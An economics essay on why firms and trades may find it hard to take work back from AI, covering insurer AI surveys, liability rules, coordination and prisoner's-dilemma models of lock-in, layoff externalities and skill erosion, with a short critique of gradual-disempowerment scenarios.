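Several widely quoted figures on insurers' use of AI come from one survey of 93 companies by state insurance regulators, in which 84% said they used AI or machine learning. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports from this survey that 37% used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, which broadly means checking that care is necessary. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing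 by the Kansas legislature's research staff (KLRD), gives higher figures of 68% for authorization approvals and 71% for utilization management, but these cover only companies selling individual plans and include companies still exploring AI.

The regulators counted generalized linear models as AI, according to their memo, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). Insurers had long used ordinary statistical models of this kind for prediction, so some of the 84% may have delegated very little. The memo also reports that, of the 76 companies that sold individual plans, 52 were using or considering AI to approve requests, but only 9 to deny them. In a separate survey by DataSpring, 44% of medical plans reported using AI for prior authorization in 2025.

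Less is known about hospitals, and Mello and colleagues say there is still little concrete evidence of how much AI is used in insurance work. Most of the figures concern money. The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle over charges* (2026) reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of insurers, linked about $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive coding with AI. The association says only that AI coding "may" explain the spending, and insurers have an interest in showing that hospitals overcharge.

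A hospital that gave up AI scribes, which are programs that write up consultations, could lose revenue if its competitors kept them. Axios' *Future of Health Care* cites a study in which doctors who adopted a scribe billed for more services, worth $3,044 a year per physician. If that figure held for a hospital with 200 physicians, returning to human note-taking would reduce its revenue by about $609,000 a year, and it would also have to pay the note-takers' wages. The study found an association, so AI may not have caused all of the increase.

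Insurers' reactions could add to this loss. Axios reports that some are reducing payments or cracking down on coding practices. Suppose an insurer cuts its rates for all hospitals by 2% because AI has pushed up the average bill. A hospital with human coders takes the same cut, although its own bills never rose. This externality makes leaving AI less attractive to each hospital as more of the others use it.

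Appeals of insurance denials work in a similar way. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the private form of the government's health insurance for older people, which found that insurers overturned nearly 82% of appealed denials. Patients and providers appeal only a small fraction of denials, so a hospital that drafts its letters with AI can pursue many cases that others would drop. A hospital whose staff write the letters themselves could still win strong appeals, but it would have to choose which ones to file. The 82% comes from the few cases that people thought worth contesting, so the success rate would probably fall if hospitals appealed everything.

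Some insurers may go further and make AI a condition of doing business. In the regulators' survey, 19 of the 76 companies with individual plans said they intended to require the doctors and hospitals in their networks to use a system, service or software with AI. This is the clearest sign in the sector of companies imposing AI on their trading partners. But these companies were only stating intentions, and the regulators defined AI so broadly that the required system might be an ordinary web portal with a statistical model behind it. A hospital clerk could fill in such a portal without delegating any work to AI.

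Several things would reduce the pressure. Mello and colleagues describe vendors that sell both sides a shared system with common data and decision rules, which could leave less to dispute. Insurers also want to keep people in some roles. Insurance Business' *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* describes a survey in which 72% of insurers and other payers said clinical recommendations should always have human review, and 60% said the same of appeals. A few insurers could still stay out. In the regulators' survey, 7 of the 93 companies had no plans to use AI, most often because they saw "no compelling business reason".

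### Regulators, courts and liability insurers

A rule can make it harder to go back to human work if complying with it requires AI. Current American health insurance rules mostly make going back easier, because they require people to take part in decisions to deny care. KFF reports that Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary. Medicare Advantage plans must have a health professional review such denials, and in Medicaid, the public program for people on low incomes, managed care plans must leave them to someone with suitable expertise.

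Insurers that follow these rules have to keep some clinical staff, who would be useful if the insurer stopped relying on AI. How useful they would be depends on how carefully they work. Mello and colleagues warn that a reviewer who relies on an AI summary of the file may start with a fixed idea of the right answer. State rules also have limited reach, because most workers with employer coverage belong to plans that their employers fund themselves, and federal law exempts those plans from most state insurance law.

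Other rules put duties on firms that use AI. Utah requires insurers to disclose AI use in reviews of medical necessity, Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated systems, and California requires periodic accuracy checks. An insurer that gave the work back to people would escape these duties, so these rules slightly increase the incentive to stop using AI.

Rules on data exchange and speed are more likely to create a barrier. Federal regulations will soon require some insurers to share authorization data through application programming interfaces, which let one program request information from another. People using ordinary software can meet that requirement. Federal rules also set shorter deadlines for decisions, which for many plans are 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for others. Human reviewers can meet those deadlines, though perhaps at a higher cost. The industry's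 real-time target is much stricter than the law, so an insurer without AI would face more pressure from competitors than from regulators.

In a pilot in six states, Medicare has contracted with technology companies to use AI in authorization decisions for certain services. A doctor may therefore have to satisfy an AI reviewer, but can still have human staff submit the same records.

The Trump administration wants Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome, while leaving general consumer protection to the states. KFF considers it unclear whether state rules on insurance reviews would survive. If Congress overrode the requirements for human review, insurers would lose one legal reason to keep clinical reviewers.

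Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in the legal paper *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that if AI becomes better than people at diagnosis, the standard of care in malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use it. Under that standard, a court asks whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent colleague would have given, and it gives heavy weight to the profession's usual practice.

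A radiologist who went back to reading scans without AI would take on a new legal risk. If she missed a tumor, the patient's lawyer could call other radiologists to testify that they would have used AI and found it. Her liability insurer might charge more to cover that risk. The risk would grow as more radiologists used AI, even if her own work were as good as before.

Professional bodies could prevent this by stating that unaided reading remains acceptable, which would give doctors a defense. Legislators could also prevent it by changing the standard, and Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau want the law to keep physicians meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

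Auditors could create similar pressure without any change in the law. An accounting firm that used AI to check every invoice might charge extra to audit a client whose records allowed only a sample. The effect on the client would again depend on the format the auditor required. If complete electronic records were enough, ordinary bookkeeping software could supply them.

### How far such standards can reach today

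In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, 22% of firms were using AI in July 2026. A customer that dealt only with AI agents would therefore shut out most potential suppliers. An exchange between agents also requires both firms to use AI. If firms traded at random, both would use AI in about 5% of pairs (0.22 × 0.22), and neither would in about 61%.

These figures are only a rough guide, because firms don't choose trading partners at random. Large firms deal with many others and can impose their own requirements, and AI users probably trade with each other more than they would by chance. But a firm that uses AI only to draft emails counts towards the 22% and could not take part in an automated exchange. For now, AI-run standards are therefore less plausible across the whole economy than in sectors such as health insurance, where a few large organizations handle huge numbers of similar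 transactions.

### A critique of gradual AI-risk scenarios

The uneven reach of these standards bears on a dispute about how humans would gradually lose influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and co-authors and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. His critique is mechanism-based, meaning that he looks for recurring social processes that could change the course of events.

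Jedlička mainly objects that both scenarios are technologically deterministic. They treat technology as the main force behind social change and give too little weight to what people and institutions decide. Their feedback loops only make the danger worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that limit it. He thinks the scenarios neglect collective action, such as the Luddites' machine-breaking in 1811–1812 and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the US, the EU and China have very different institutions.

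Jedlička adds that people may react to powerful AI before it arrives. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank does fail. Similarly, the expectation of transformative AI could provoke a response strong enough to redirect its development, which he calls a social singularity.

The pressures from competitors, trading partners and regulators partly answer the charge of determinism. They don't require technology to advance by a logic of its own, because they arise when a customer shortens a bidding window, an insurer writes a software requirement into its contracts, or a court considers what most doctors do. Jedlička similarly attributes lock-in more to coordination, sunk costs, routines and chance events than to technical superiority. His example is American railways, which had more than twenty incompatible track gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil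 War helped one of them become the standard.

His objection about feedback still holds, and the RealPage case supports it. Lawsuits by renters and prosecutors limited what the software could do. State laws on human review are another example of resistance that a purely self-reinforcing scenario leaves out. Kulveit and co-authors give reasons why resistance might weaken as AI spreads, but so far people have been able to push back in both sectors.

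The effect of collective action is harder to predict. Unions, renters or voters could press to change a requirement that no single firm can alter. But Jedlička also expects workers and companies that depend on AI to organize in its defense, and the owners of a profitable AI-run standard would have strong reason to join them. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he leaves the question of when each mechanism would be decisive to future research. If he is right, dependence on AI is unlikely to grow unopposed, but his argument gives little guidance on whether the opposition would win.

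The evidence from health insurance fits his point about divergence. An insurer in Illinois must have a clinician make any denial on medical grounds, while an employer's self-funded plan in the same state is probably exempt. Differences between countries could be larger still. But multinational companies may narrow them. For example, a manufacturer that uses one automated purchasing system worldwide gives its suppliers in every country the same bidding window.

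## Why cheap individual switching can leave everyone stuck

A small game with invented numbers shows how pressure from customers and competitors can keep a whole trade using AI. Suppose every freight broker has delegated dispatching to AI, and let $y$ be the share of brokers that have since gone back to human dispatchers. Over the coming year, a broker earns

$$\text{AI work: } 10 + 6(1-y) \qquad\qquad \text{Human work: } 12 + 6y$$

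A broker that returns also pays the switching cost k once.

Without the network effect, AI earns 10 and dispatchers earn 12, so dispatchers are slightly better. The 6 is the strength of the network effect. A broker with dispatchers misses the loads that customers buy through automated systems, and a broker with AI has few systems to bid into once customers have gone back to the telephone. This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by doing what the others do, so more than one outcome can be stable.

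The table gives the payoffs when k is 1.

| Share returned, $y$ | AI work | Human work, after paying k | Human work, k already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| 1/3 | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| 5/12 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 14.5 |
| 5/6 | 11 | 16 | 17 |
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 18 |

When all the brokers use AI, each earns 16. A broker that stops using it alone earns 11, but if they all stop together, each earns 17. They would all prefer to stop together, but none of them has a reason to go first.

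The critical share, $y^*$, is the smallest share of brokers that must return together before returning pays for each of them. It is the point at which a broker does equally well by returning with the others or by staying with AI while they go:

$$12 + 6y^* - k = 10 + 6(1-y^*) \quad\Rightarrow\quad y^* = \frac{4+k}{12}$$

When k is 1, the critical share is 5/12, or about 42%. If returning were free (k = 0), it would still be 1/3. A broker that returns alone ends up 5 worse off than if it had stayed with AI, and k accounts for only 1 of that. The other 4 is business lost to brokers still using AI, which cheaper hiring or retraining would not bring back.

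How strong the network effect must be to cause this depends on how much better human work is on its merits. If $g$ replaces the 6 in both formulas, the critical share becomes

$$y^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{2-k}{2g}$$

When k is 1, a broker gains by returning alone if $g$ is below 1. If $g$ is above 1, the broker stays with AI until a critical share of brokers has returned, and that share approaches one half as $g$ grows. For a task such as summarizing internal meetings, $g$ is close to zero and the problem does not arise.

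When the share of brokers who have returned reaches the critical 5/12, they earn 13.5 each, well below the 16 they earned when everyone used AI. Returning makes sense for them only because staying with AI would now pay no better and because they expect the rest to follow. A group would need to include 5/6 of the trade to be sure of gaining even if nobody followed. An organizer who signs up half the brokers can start a general return, but those members will earn less than they did before if the rest are slow to join them.

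A return can also stall partway. Once a broker has paid k, it has no reason to go back to AI unless the share of returned brokers falls below 1/3. If 40% have returned, they will stay with dispatchers and the other 60% will stay with AI, because no broker can do better by switching alone.

### Collective switching costs

Economists call the part of the cost of switching that comes from other people's choices a collective switching cost, a term Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian used in their book *Information Rules*. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of research on switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that this cost arises when users choose in turn and early choices constrain later ones. They call a network effect strong if it outweighs each user's own preference between two products. Everyone using the first product is then an equilibrium, and so is everyone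 using the second, even if one of these outcomes is better for all.

The brokers' game doesn't explain how they all came to use AI. If everyone still had dispatchers, a lone broker that adopted AI would earn 10 instead of 18, so the network effect that now keeps brokers on AI should have kept them off it. One explanation is that the network effect came later. Suppose that at first customers dealt equally well with either kind of broker, and an AI vendor offered an introductory discount worth 3 a year. Brokers would then have earned 13 with AI and 12 with dispatchers. Once brokers had adopted AI, customers installed automated purchasing and the vendor ended the discount. Farrell and Klemperer describe this pattern of low prices followed by high ones as common where buyers will later find it costly to leave.

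W. Brian Arthur's work on increasing returns describes how such a lead can grow. A widely used technology improves as its makers learn, becomes cheaper to produce at scale, and becomes more useful as more people use compatible products. A product that starts out slightly worse can therefore become the better choice for each new buyer. Early events, including accidents, then have more influence than later ones. Farrell and Klemperer call this "excess early power", because early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters'.

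Expectations matter as much as past choices. Farrell and Klemperer cite research finding that the announcement of a rival format, DIVX, delayed adoption of DVD players. This happened because buyers did not want to own the format that lost. A broker deciding whether to rehire dispatchers has a similar concern. If a few large customers credibly announced that they would take telephone bids again, that might encourage rehiring more than a retraining subsidy would.

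### Moving one after another

The brokers' game assumes that they all decide at once, without seeing what the others do. In practice they could decide one at a time, which would make the trap much weaker.

Suppose there are only three brokers, who decide in a known order, and each can see what the earlier ones did. If the first two have returned, the third earns 17 by following them and 12 by staying with AI, so it follows. The second broker can predict this. If the first has returned, the second returns too, because the third will then follow and the second will earn 17, the highest payoff in the game. The first broker can work all of this out, so it returns and the other two follow, without needing an agreement or a common date.

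Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner made this argument in 1985. If firms know that they all prefer the change, they make it one after another, and the industry does not get stuck with a standard that everyone dislikes. Farrell and Klemperer accept that choosing in sequence removes the clearest traps, in which everyone would be better off with another outcome, but only "if one trusts long chains of backward induction". The chain is short with three brokers, but with a thousand, the first has to trust that the other 999 will all reason the same way.

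Farrell and Saloner also showed that inertia can return when firms do not know each other's preferences. Suppose the first broker believes that the others will follow with probability $p$, and that nobody will move if it does not. It returns only if

$$17p + 11(1-p) > 16$$

so it must be more than 5/6 sure of them. With k at zero it would still have to be more than 2/3 sure. All the brokers could privately want dispatchers back, and if each were only 60% confident in the others, none would go first.

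This calculation treats a failed return as final, but a broker with a low k might be able to try dispatchers for a month and then go back to AI. If the others decide within that month and readopting AI is free, the broker risks one month of low earnings instead of twelve. The confidence it needs then falls from 83% to about 73% with k at 1, and from 67% to about 18% with k at zero. Cheap switching therefore does little for a broker that returns to dispatchers alone and permanently, but it could help a lot if the broker is willing to experiment. The benefit disappears if customers who leave during the trial stay away, or if the AI vendor charges heavily for readmission.

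### The dispute over how common lock-in is

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often stay stuck for long with a worse technology when someone could have fixed the problem. A remedy is only worthwhile if it costs less than the gain. In the brokers' game, returning together is worth 1 to each broker. If organizing this cost each of them 1.5 in meetings, lawyers and lost loads, they would be right to stay with AI, even if they wished they had never adopted it.

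Farrell and Klemperer report that Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the common claim that the Betamax video format was better than VHS, which defeated it. In software, Liebowitz and Margolis find that products succeed when reviewers rate their quality higher, and that prices do not systematically rise after one product wins the market. They also point out that if users agree on which outcome is best, that outcome is an equilibrium, and that side payments, communication and choosing in sequence can all help users reach it.

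Farrell and Klemperer also suggest that network effects may run out once a network reaches a modest size, just as a telephone user gains little from the ten-millionth subscriber. In the brokers' game, suppose customers reopen all their telephone lines once a tenth of brokers have dispatchers, so that human work earns its full 18 from then on. The critical share then falls from 42% to about 8%. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of file sharing that found this pattern, but they also cite Carl Shapiro's view that network effects are less likely to run out than ordinary economies of scale.

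Farrell and Klemperer judge that case studies and statistical work have not settled the dispute over whether the resulting equilibria are efficient. The theory is hard to test because it predicts that outcomes depend on small early events and respond little to later changes in cost or taste. Economists also rarely have a direct measure of whether a market chose well. Good products may win for reasons that fit both views. Farrell and Klemperer cite Timothy Bresnahan's argument that software markets open up to real competition only at rare moments, so a product needs both high quality and good timing to win.

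Some features of delegation to AI support Liebowitz and Margolis's view. Most firms can use people and AI at the same time. Farrell and Klemperer note that many households owned both a video recorder and a DVD player, which weakened the pull of either format. A broker could keep a few dispatchers for difficult loads while its AI system bids on the rest. Large customers could also help brokers coordinate, since one retailer that accepts telephone bids changes the payoffs of every broker that serves it.

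Inertia is also more likely because firms often don't know how well AI is working for their rivals, and may not hear when a rival gives the work back to people. A dissatisfied broker may therefore see little sign that others are dissatisfied too, and Farrell and Saloner expected inertia in that situation.

Firms may also want different outcomes. Suppose 30% of brokers have unusually good AI systems that earn them an extra 3, so they get 19 when everyone uses AI. If the other 70% stopped using AI, each broker in this minority would earn 14.8 by keeping it and 15.2 by following the majority. They would all follow, and everyone would end up at 17. Each broker in the majority would have gained 1 and each in the minority would have lost 2, so the trade as a whole would be barely better off. Economists call it excess momentum when a bandwagon carries a group into a change that does more harm than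 good. That could happen here if the minority were slightly larger and still followed the rest.

Better AI could end the problem without any broker going back to human workers. If better systems raised what AI earns on its merits from 10 to 11, each broker would earn 17 with everyone on AI, and they would gain nothing by all switching back. In this game, brokers are trapped only while people do the work better, or more cheaply, than the AI systems that replaced them.

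### When a joint return would not last

In a prisoner's dilemma, getting everyone to return at the same time would not be enough. Let $x$ be the share of brokers using AI, and suppose they earn

$$\text{Human work: } 10 - 6x \qquad\qquad \text{AI work: } 14 - 6x$$

Each broker's use of AI now harms the whole trade, for example because brokers stop training junior dispatchers. When all brokers use AI, each earns 8. If they all used dispatchers, each would earn 10, or 9 in the first year after paying the switching cost k of 1. They would all gain by switching back together.

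But in the prisoner's dilemma, a broker earns 4 more by using AI, whatever the others do. After a successful joint return, the first broker to delegate again would get 14 while the rest got slightly less than 10, and the others would soon copy it. The return would hold only while something, such as a tax or a fine, took away the extra 4, and it would start to fail as soon as enforcement stopped. In the coordination game, the return would hold without enforcement, because a broker that delegated again after everyone had returned would see its earnings fall from 18 to 10.

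One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask what would happen to the first firm to delegate again. If it would lose customers because they had gone back to telephones, the trade mainly needs a way to move together. If it would undercut everyone else, the trade needs permanent rules. Many trades will have some of both, and a regulator who mistook a prisoner's dilemma for a coordination game might arrange a return that firms abandoned within a year.

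### The AI layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from consumer spending. Workers who lose their jobs to AI buy less. The firm that replaced them keeps all the savings on wages but shares the loss of sales with its competitors.

In their model, $N$ identical firms sell to the same market. A worker costs $w$ per task and an AI system costs $c$, so automating a task saves $s = w - c$. Workers spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their income on what these firms sell, and new jobs or benefits replace a fraction $\eta$ of the income that displaced workers lose. Each automated task therefore reduces the market's sales by

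$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

The firm that automates bears only $\ell/N$ of this. If AI is equally easy to introduce for every task, each firm automates everything when $s$ is greater than $\ell/N$, but automation raises the firms' combined profit only when $s$ is greater than $\ell$. When $s$ is between $\ell/N$ and $\ell$, every firm automates and earns less than it would have if none had.

The brokers' prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with a saving of 4 and a total loss of 6. A firm with the market to itself would bear the whole 6, so it would keep its workers. Two competitors would each bear 3, so both would automate. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss.

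Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then assume that each further task is harder to automate, with a friction $f$ that sets how fast the difficulty rises. The share of tasks that each firm automates, and the share that would maximize joint profit, are

$$\alpha_{\text{firm}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{f}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{joint}} = \frac{s-\ell}{f}$$

In one illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new income replaces 30% of what displaced workers lose. With seven firms and $f$ equal to the wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, though all would profit most if each automated 35%. Workers and owners would both be better off at the lower rate.

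An agreement among some of the firms would help only a little. If four of the seven acted as one, they would cut their automation to 50%, while the other three would stay at 65% and benefit from the extra demand. Even an agreement among all seven would be fragile, since each firm would gain by breaking it. Firms cannot easily check how much their rivals automate, and cheating is harder to detect when there are many firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that much of the investment is irreversible, so firms cannot undo a breach by punishing it later. A low k would weaken this last reason, because a firm that could rehire people cheaply could also be pressured into complying again.

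They favor a tax on each automated task, equal to the part of the loss that falls on rivals:

$$\tau^* = \ell\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

In the example with seven firms, this is 30% of a wage per task and would lower automation from 65% to 35%. A universal basic income or an ordinary tax on profits would leave the 65% unchanged, because neither affects what a firm gains by automating one more task. Retraining would help by raising $\eta$. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, so that $\eta$ exceeded 1, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy.

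The case for the tax holds only if the lost spending does not return by another route. When income moves from workers to owners, who save more of it, interest rates should fall until other people borrow and spend the savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that when this works smoothly, the lost demand moves elsewhere and does not justify the tax. They argue that the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. Their model has one period and no interest rate, so it cannot show how much demand would disappear in practice.

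They also do not claim that firms are already caught in the trap. They report that US employers announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, and they describe their result as a structural vulnerability. They would take falling profits in industries with many layoffs as a sign of the trap, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. In the model, if AI becomes cheap enough, automating every task also maximizes joint profit, and the tax would no longer correct anything. The remaining problem would be how to share the income, and they suggest a basic income funded by taxing profits.

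The paper is about how far firms automate initially, but its reasoning also applies to reversing that automation. A date chosen by a trade association would not get firms at 65% to go back to 35%. The tax would give them a reason to go back and stay there, if the tax saving exceeded the cost of rehiring.

### Delegation without checking

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* models whether people check what AI gives them, using a payoff formula that combines a network effect with falling quality. Responsible users in this model still delegate a great deal, but they verify the output when the stakes are high. Other users accept it by default and produce more. Checking takes individual effort but benefits everyone, so the model treats accepting everything as the selfish option.

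The paper calls the bad outcome "delegation lock-in". Careful users start to accept unchecked output because most others already do and those who take time to verify fall behind. The quality of delegated work may rise while few people delegate and decline only once adoption passes a critical level. That would make the damage hard to foresee, since early experience would be good.

Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the paper describes a coordination game for small groups such as a start-up or a school project. Each member either discloses their AI use and keeps a record of sources, or does neither. Everyone prefers that all disclose, but each does best by doing what the others do. The paper predicts that discussion will work well here, because people who talk about a norm feel bound by it and a small group can see who ignores it. Across a whole society, it predicts that institutions would have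 to impose such norms through audits, penalties and rules on provenance.

It also describes two outcomes other than lock-in. A lasting minority of careful users could prevent everyone from drifting into unchecked delegation, or institutions could establish strict standards. Lock-in might not last either. If buyers can no longer tell checked work from unchecked work, undetected errors may accumulate until the arrangement breaks down. The paper has no data on how many users fall into each group, so it doesn't establish which outcome is most likely.

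Instead of fully reversing its delegation to AI, a trade could keep its AI systems and restore only human checking, which would need fewer people than restoring the work itself. But the same incentives would still apply. If checking slows a firm down and customers cannot see the difference, the only firm that checks will lose business to the others.

### The same trap can keep AI out

Coordination failure can also prevent a sector from fully adopting AI. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors in a public health system who have a new AI tool. Some tools help each doctor separately, while others deliver most of their value only if a whole clinic reorganizes around them. Ercole argues that tools of the second kind often end up installed everywhere without changing how clinics work.

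His main example is the AI scribe. A doctor who uses one saves time on notes straight away. The larger gain, more appointments per day, requires changes to booking, administration and the flow of patients. A doctor who is alone in trying to see more patients has to work against a booking system and support staff that still follow the old schedule.

Each doctor can reject the tool, adopt it partially by using it only for convenience, or adopt it genuinely by changing working patterns. Suppose partial adoption costs 1 and brings a private benefit of 3. Genuine adoption costs 5 and brings a private benefit of 2, plus 8 more once enough of the clinic has changed. The numbers are invented but fit Ercole's assumptions. A lone genuine adopter loses 3, so everyone adopts partially and gains 2, although each would gain 5 if they all adopted genuinely.

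Partial adopters also count toward the tipping point, though less than genuine ones. If the extra benefit begins when effective adoption reaches one half, and a partial adopter counts as one fifth of a genuine adopter, then about three eighths of the doctors must adopt genuinely before the rest follow. Below that share, the clinic drifts back to partial use, because doctors in this model copy colleagues who do better than average.

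Doctors may also hold back because they expect the hospital to break a promise to share the gains, or because colleagues who still work the old way may disapprove of those who change. Ercole finds that the hospital's temptation to break its promise grows with the size of the gain, and he concludes that the most valuable systems are the hardest to adopt fully. He recommends setting the split of gains by contract, having whole teams adopt together, and concentrating subsidies on the first group until it reaches the tipping point. The same methods could help a group of firms give work back to people, since those firms would also need to move together.

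The model is theoretical, and Ercole has not fitted it to data from any clinic. It also depends on the assumption that partial adopters get none of the extra benefit. If shorter waiting lists made life easier for every doctor, those who had not changed their habits would get 10 in the example while genuine adopters got 5. Doctors would then abandon full adoption, and the clinic would face a prisoner's dilemma instead of a coordination problem.

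The partial adoption trap is a reason to be cautious about surveys of AI use. A hospital where every doctor uses an AI scribe counts as a complete adopter, but if its schedules and staffing have not changed, it could stop using the scribes next week with little disruption. High adoption figures are therefore weak evidence that a sector would struggle to go back. In a clinic that has fully reorganized, by contrast, Ercole assumes that the cost of the new way of working falls over time and never rises again, because people forget how they used to work. That forgetting would also raise the cost of going back, which his model does not include.

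## The skills and knowledge a general return would need

If all the firms in a trade agreed to take work back from AI on the same date, they would solve their coordination problem but still need people who know how to do the work. A firm that takes work back alone can usually find such people, because its competitors aren't looking for them.

Consider a trade of 1,000 firms, each of which would need 50 workers to manage without AI. All the figures here are invented. There are 5,000 qualified people available, and training schemes turn out 2,000 more each year. One firm returning alone needs 1% of the available people. All the firms together need 50,000, so they have to wait

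$$\frac{50{,}000 - 5{,}000}{2{,}000} = 22.5 \text{ years}$$

The people available now could staff only 100 firms. If this trade had the same critical share as freight brokers, about 42%, a joint return would need about 21,000 workers and take eight years.

These waits depend heavily on how many people leave the trade and how training responds. If 5% of qualified people retired or changed careers each year, the pool would stop growing at 40,000, when the 2,000 people leaving each year matched the 2,000 arriving, and a fifth of the jobs would stay permanently empty. But if newly qualified workers taught others, so that each year's trainees always equalled 40% of the pool, the trade would have 50,000 people in about seven years.

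Higher wages would also help the whole trade less than they would help one firm. A single firm can hire workers away from its rivals by paying more, but when every firm raises pay, the trade gains workers only by attracting trainees or bringing back people who had left.

### Why firms let the pool shrink

The fallback stock is the people, procedures and knowledge available at a given time to do the work without AI. Firms can share a written procedure at almost no cost, but a dispatcher can work for only one broker at a time.

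Suppose it costs a broker 3 a year to keep one dispatcher in practice. Each year there is a 10% chance that AI systems fail so badly that the whole trade has to go back to people, and a practised dispatcher would then be worth 50. The expected benefit is 5 a year, so the dispatcher is worth keeping. But in an emergency other brokers would try to hire the dispatcher away, and the first broker would have to pay most of the 50 in wages to prevent it. If the broker expected to keep only a fifth of the value, its own expected benefit would be 1 a year, and it would let the dispatcher go. Other brokers would do the same, and the trade would lose dispatchers who were worth more to it than they cost to keep.

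Dispatchers could in principle solve this themselves by accepting low pay now in return for very high pay in an emergency. Few people could afford to do this, since the emergency might not come during their careers.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a similar gap between private and social value. Adaptive capacity here means the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems and find new ways of working, which people maintain by exploring problems for themselves. Let $a$ be the intensity of AI use, $B(a)$ its current benefit and $H$ the future value of the capacity $z$ that remains. Users and society weigh that future value differently:

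$$\text{Users: } B(a) + \beta_P H(z(a)) \qquad \text{Society: } B(a) + \beta_S H(z(a)), \quad \beta_S > \beta_P$$

Society's weight is larger because some benefits of exploration go to others, for example through mentoring and public discussion of how to solve a problem. If AI replaces exploration, users choose more AI than is best for society. In Battu's numerical illustration, the weights are 0.035 for users and 0.58 for society. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best AI intensity is then about 0.47 for society and 1 for users, and at 1 capacity eventually collapses. The size of this gap reflects the chosen weights. Battu also accepts that some exploration is redundant, so the argument doesn't justify preserving every human skill.

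### A lone holdout among AI users

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) models how skill loss can stop a population from giving up AI. The model covers individual people, not firms. In its simplest version, a person who works without AI earns an amount equal to their skill $s$, which runs from 0 to 1, and a person who works with AI earns a fixed benefit $b$ whatever their skill.

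Skill grows with practice and erodes with reliance on AI:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \begin{cases} \lambda_H(1-s) & \text{without AI} \\ -\lambda_A s & \text{with AI} \end{cases}$$

Each week, a person working without AI closes a fixed fraction of the gap to full skill, and a person using AI loses a fixed fraction of their remaining skill.

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, the person copies them with probability

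$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\text{peer's earnings} - \text{own earnings})$$

Lambiotte sets $\beta$ at 0.8, so people are more likely to copy a peer who earns more but sometimes copy one who earns less. They don't consider what they would earn after switching. An AI user with a skill of 0.1 might copy an expert who earns 0.9 and then earn only 0.1.

In a population of experts, everyone has a skill of 1. The first person to use AI earns $b$, and others tend to copy that person only if $b$ is greater than 1, meaning that AI does better than they do.

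Going back is harder because the first person to give up AI, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, has almost no skill left. Suppose people reconsider once a week on average and skills take about five weeks to adapt, which matches the model's default values. The holdout's skill then rises to 0.18 after one week, 0.33 after two and 0.63 after five. But each week the holdout sees a colleague using AI and has roughly an even chance of copying them, so a typical holdout lasts only about two weeks.

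For the population to stop using AI, each holdout must on average persuade more than one AI user to stop before the holdout goes back to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens only if the holdout's skill, averaged over the whole time without AI, is greater than $b$. At the default values, $b$ must be below 0.32. In simulations that placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a general return disappeared as $b$ rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

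If $b$, the value of AI work relative to an expert's, is between 0.32 and 1, neither a population of experts working without AI nor a population of AI users changes how it works. At $b = 0.6$, for example, AI work is worth 60% of an expert's, but AI users keep using it because they are no longer experts.

### Forgetting and relearning

When earnings have very little influence on whom people copy, the return threshold has a simple formula:

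$$\theta^* = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{2\lambda_H}{\lambda_R}$$

$\lambda_R$ is the rate at which people reconsider. At the default values, $\rho$ is 0.4, which gives a threshold of 0.29. The exact threshold is higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up first.

The return threshold depends on how much skill a holdout can relearn before giving up. If relearning is twice as fast, the threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so people would stop using AI at a higher benefit. The speed of forgetting, $\lambda_A$, does not appear in the formula because a holdout in a fully dependent population starts with no skill, however long that skill took to disappear.

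Forgetting affects how easily a population becomes dependent in the first place. The table gives Lambiotte's results for three speeds of forgetting, with relearning speed fixed.

| Speed of forgetting | Return threshold | Share of AI users that tips the population when $b$ = 0.6 | Weeks of temporary advantage that lock it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of relearning | 0.32 | 71% | 21 |
| Same as relearning | 0.32 | 59% | 16 |
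| Twice the speed of relearning | 0.32 | 48% | 13 |

Faster forgetting lowers the tipping share because some people working without AI have only recently stopped using it. The more they forgot while using it, the worse they are at the job now and the less reason others have to copy them.

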